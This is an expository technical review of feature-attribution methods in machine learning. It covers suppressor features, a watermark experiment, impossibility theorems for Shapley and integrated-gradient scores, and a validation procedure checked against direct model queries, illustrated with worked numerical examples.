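Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a blood glucose test for diabetes. The patient has ignored the doctor's request to skip breakfast, and the reading is

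G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

Here C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15 percent of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. C is unrelated to Y, so it is useless for predicting Y on its own. But an optimal model subtracts 0.4·C from the reading, which halves the variance of the noise. For a reading of 125, this model gives a 3 percent probability of diabetes after a breakfast with 60 units of carbohydrate and a 66 percent probability after one with 35.

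Shapley values give high carbohydrate intake a negative score, which a reader could mistake for evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes a similar two-feature dataset in which every optimal model gives the suppressor a nonzero weight. The weight remains nonzero even after a common transformation removes the correlation between the features.

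Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant". Applied to the breakfast example, they give different answers:

| Meaning of "irrelevant" | Is carbohydrate intake irrelevant? |
|---|---|
| The model's output does not depend on it | No |
| It carries no information about diabetes by itself | Yes |
| It adds no information to the glucose reading | No |
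| Leaving it out does not worsen the best possible predictions | No |
| Changing it does not change whether the patient has diabetes | Yes |

Raskutti and colleagues place gradient methods, including integrated gradients (IG), under the first meaning, which concerns only the model. They also distinguish what a method is meant to measure from what a score of zero shows. For example, IG gives a feature a score of zero whenever it equals its baseline, so a zero does not show that the model ignores the feature.

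Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature salience* that high scores for suppressors make attribution unsuitable for finding flawed models or making scientific discoveries. They hold that a feature can be important only if it is associated with the target. This requirement is reasonable when looking for signs of a disease. But a doctor using the glucose model needs to know that a wrong entry for breakfast could change the prediction from 3 to 66 percent, and a score of zero would hide this.

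Requiring every feature to be informative by itself can also miss interactions such as XOR. Martin and Haufe therefore keep the other features in the calculation but treat them as set by an outside intervention instead of observed. If someone sets the glucose reading artificially, breakfast no longer affects it, so knowing what the patient ate does not help predict diabetes, and breakfast's score is zero. The method requires knowing which features cause which, and this cannot be learned from the model alone.

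Benchmark designers should state what their tests are meant to measure. A test that counts a suppressor's score as an error penalizes a method for correctly identifying a feature the model uses. Dummy features like those in *Regional Explanations* are a less controversial test because the model ignores them and they are independent of one another.

### The watermark experiment

Clark and colleagues also tested whether scores reflect what a network has learned about a feature. They added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one set of networks on images in which 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had the watermark, so it helped identify the animal. They trained another set on images in which half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it didn't help.

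The first set of models, trained with an informative watermark, clearly relied on it. Their AUC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 when the watermark was informative and 0.79 when it was not. Yet the attribution maps were much the same for both sets. Pixels in the watermarked area scored about twice the image average. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 percent of the variation in IG's scores for that area. Across all the training conditions, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 64 percent of the variation.

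The baseline may explain part of this. When Clark and colleagues reversed the color encoding so that larger numbers meant darker pixels, the networks classified the images about equally well, but for both sets IG now gave the area a lower score with the watermark than without it. They used each method's default settings. If IG's default baseline was all zeros, as is common, reversing the encoding changed the baseline from black to white, which is closer to the bright watermark.

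The experiment is strong evidence against using these maps to find out whether a watermark is informative, but weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the networks. Networks from the second set may use watermarked pixels to subtract the watermark from the picture. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which removes the distinction between evidence for a dog and evidence for a cat. A more direct check would be to add the watermark to each photograph and record how much each network's output changes.

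### An impossibility theorem

Checks against known answers and direct interventions matter because attribution scores are mathematically limited in what they can show about how the output responds to changes in the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers an analyst who has only a feature's score and must decide which of two ways the output responds, such as rising or falling, when that feature moves within a certain range around its current value.

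Any rule for making this choice has two guaranteed success rates, which are its lowest chances of being right for a rising model and for a falling one. The theorem states that these rates add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin achieves this, with 1/2 for each. The result holds under the following conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear, as IG and SHAP are. Linear here means only that each feature's score in an additive model depends on its own function alone.
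- At least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the range of changes that the analyst is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either response inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Three models of a single feature show why the theorem holds. Each consists of straight lines between the listed values, the input is 2, the baseline is 0, and the analyst asks about changes between 1 and 3:

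| Model | Output at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | Score | Effect of raising the input to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −3 | +1 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. Models A and B have the same score but respond in opposite ways. Models A and C have different scores, even though they respond identically within the range. The score depends on how the model behaves between 0 and 1, which is outside the range. Adding features that the model ignores does not help, because they score zero and the full difference still goes to the first feature.

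The theorem concerns the worst models in the class, and real networks could be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove a result about averages, which covers models of the form a·x² − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baselines average zero and their squares average between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models. The proposition states only the condition on the squares, which is not enough, because with the single baseline 0.87 the signs differ for only about 1 percent of the models.

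### Experiments with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They changed individual features by up to 10 percent of their range and recorded the outputs. They checked whether the attribution scores could predict which direction of change raised the output and which features had a large effect.

SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, where small networks may be nearly linear around the input. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

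The way Bilodeau and colleagues read the scores may explain part of this. In the test of direction, they took a high score to mean that raising the feature raises the output. They chose this reading because applied studies use it. But for the model 2x at x = −1, with a baseline of 0, the IG score is −2, although raising x raises the output. Dividing the score by the feature's change from the baseline, −1, gives the correct slope of 2. This problem doesn't arise when every feature's baseline is its minimum value, because the change is then never negative, which may help explain why this baseline generally did better than the mean. A better reading could help with many networks but not in the worst case, because the theorem covers every way of reading a score, including dividing it by the change.

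### What the theorem leaves untouched

Despite the theorem, the scores can still be used to answer other questions. For models A, B and C, the scores of 1, 1 and −3 equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. With several features, the scores still sum to the exact difference between the output at the input and the output at the stated baseline, although a single score need not equal the effect of resetting that feature.

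The theorem also does not apply when the analyst knows that the model belongs to a restricted class, such as linear models. In the ecological examples, researchers know the formula for the growth rate and can calculate the effect of any change. The theorem does not cover gradients either, because they do not satisfy completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably show whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output.

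The theorem limits what an analyst can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as IG's do. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties.

### Asking the model directly

Running the model on the changed input avoids the problem. Running models A and B once each at 3 is enough to tell them apart, since A gives 2 and B gives 0.

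To rule out an effect anywhere in a range, the analyst also needs a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the slope is never steeper than 2 and the range has length 1. If the output changes by 0.2 somewhere in the range, that change must develop over a distance of at least 0.1, so ten evenly spaced runs are certain to detect a change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for random runs, and note that a limit on the slope does not make the attribution scores reliable.

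Direct queries require many model runs when many features can change together, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of models whose output changes by over 1 percent when ten pixels change by up to 5 percent, assuming slopes of at most 1.

A related theorem concerns recourse, meaning advice on what a person could change to get a different decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can in general both provide useful recourse and change only slightly when the input changes slightly. For example, suppose a model accepts applicants whose value is below −1 or above 1. An applicant just above 0 should increase their value and one just below 0 should decrease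 it, so useful advice must reverse direction at 0. Fokkema and colleagues suggest allowing more than one attribution for the same input, which here would show both directions.

### A validation procedure

Gradient scores are still useful for choosing which changes to measure in a large model. The following procedure combines them with direct measurements:

1. State the question, the output and the baseline.
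2. Recalculate the scores with other baselines that would also be defensible for this question.
3. Change a sample of single features and measure the effects exactly. Include features with low scores as well as high ones.
4. Measure the joint effects of the top features, using more than one method to choose them.
5. Report the error of the scores and the part of the total change that the measured effects do not explain.

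Suppose a model predicts a shop's daily sales, in thousands of dollars, from a discount d, advertising a, stock s and two card terminals, t₁ and t₂:

f = 2·d² + 4·a·s + 3·(t₁ + t₂ − t₁·t₂)

The five features are stock, advertising, a discount and two card terminals, and each ranges from 0 to 1. Advertising works only if the shop has stock, and either terminal is enough for card payments. Today all five features are 1 and the prediction is 9. The owner wants to know how much the prediction would fall if the shop lost one of these features, so the baseline is zero for each. Another sensible baseline for judging today's sales is an ordinary day, with stock and both terminals but no discount or advertising.

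| Feature | IG from zero | IG from ordinary day | Gradient times input | Measured fall when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Advertising | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stock | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| First terminal | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second terminal | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Change from baseline | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Changing the baseline raises advertising's score from 2 to 4 and lowers stock's from 2 to 0. Both sets of IG scores are complete. The second set correctly describes what the discount and advertising add to an ordinary day, but it doesn't answer the owner's question about losing stock.

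For that question, the IG scores computed from a zero baseline have exactly the right sum but are off by 1.4 on average. The gradient-times-input scores are off by only 0.4 on average, although their sum is too high by 3. Someone who checked only the sum would therefore choose IG, even though gradient times input is closer to the measured changes.

Losing both advertising and stock lowers the prediction by 4, although their separate effects add up to 8. Losing both terminals lowers it by 3, but losing either one alone has no effect. Testing only pairs of features with the largest measured effects would miss the terminals, but their IG scores of 1.5 are a reason to test them.

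The single effects sum to 10 and the total change is 9, which leaves a remainder of −1. The remainder is small only because the backup effect of +3 between the terminals offsets most of the overlap of −4 between advertising and stock. Once the owner includes both pairs, the remainder is 0. A fair report would give the scores from both baselines, the average error of 1.4 or 0.4 for single changes, and the two joint effects.

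In a model with 1,000 features, one could measure 100 randomly chosen single changes and all 190 pairs among 20 leading features. With the original input and the baseline, this takes at most 292 runs. The random sample estimates the average error across all features, but the pairs can't rule out interactions elsewhere. A large remainder would show that important effects are missing, but a small one could again result from cancellation. The measurements also describe only the model, so finding out whether a feature is a suppressor requires data about the target.

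### The ten-item reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that use attribution. It has ten items in three groups:

| Group | What a study should report | What the procedure above adds |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The model and output, the definition of a feature, the baseline | Results from other defensible baselines |
| Method | How features are made absent, the path or sampling design, the axioms satisfied, the approximation error and random seeds | Nothing |
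| Evidence | A sanity check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, known failure modes | Exact single and joint effects, the unexplained remainder |

The checklist is better than the validation procedure for reproducing a result because it covers details the procedure omits, such as whether a heat map shows signed or absolute scores and whether the analyst smoothed or clipped them. But it requires weaker evidence. An insertion or deletion score satisfies the faithfulness item, even though such scores can be biased toward a method that uses the same replacement value as the test.

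Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with two sample reports. The first describes IG on an image classifier, with a blurred baseline, 200 steps and an integration error below 1 percent. It gives an insertion score of 0.74 but omits how the scores would change with another baseline. The second covers a credit model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It includes a warning that the method understates their joint effect, but no four-corner difference to measure their interaction.
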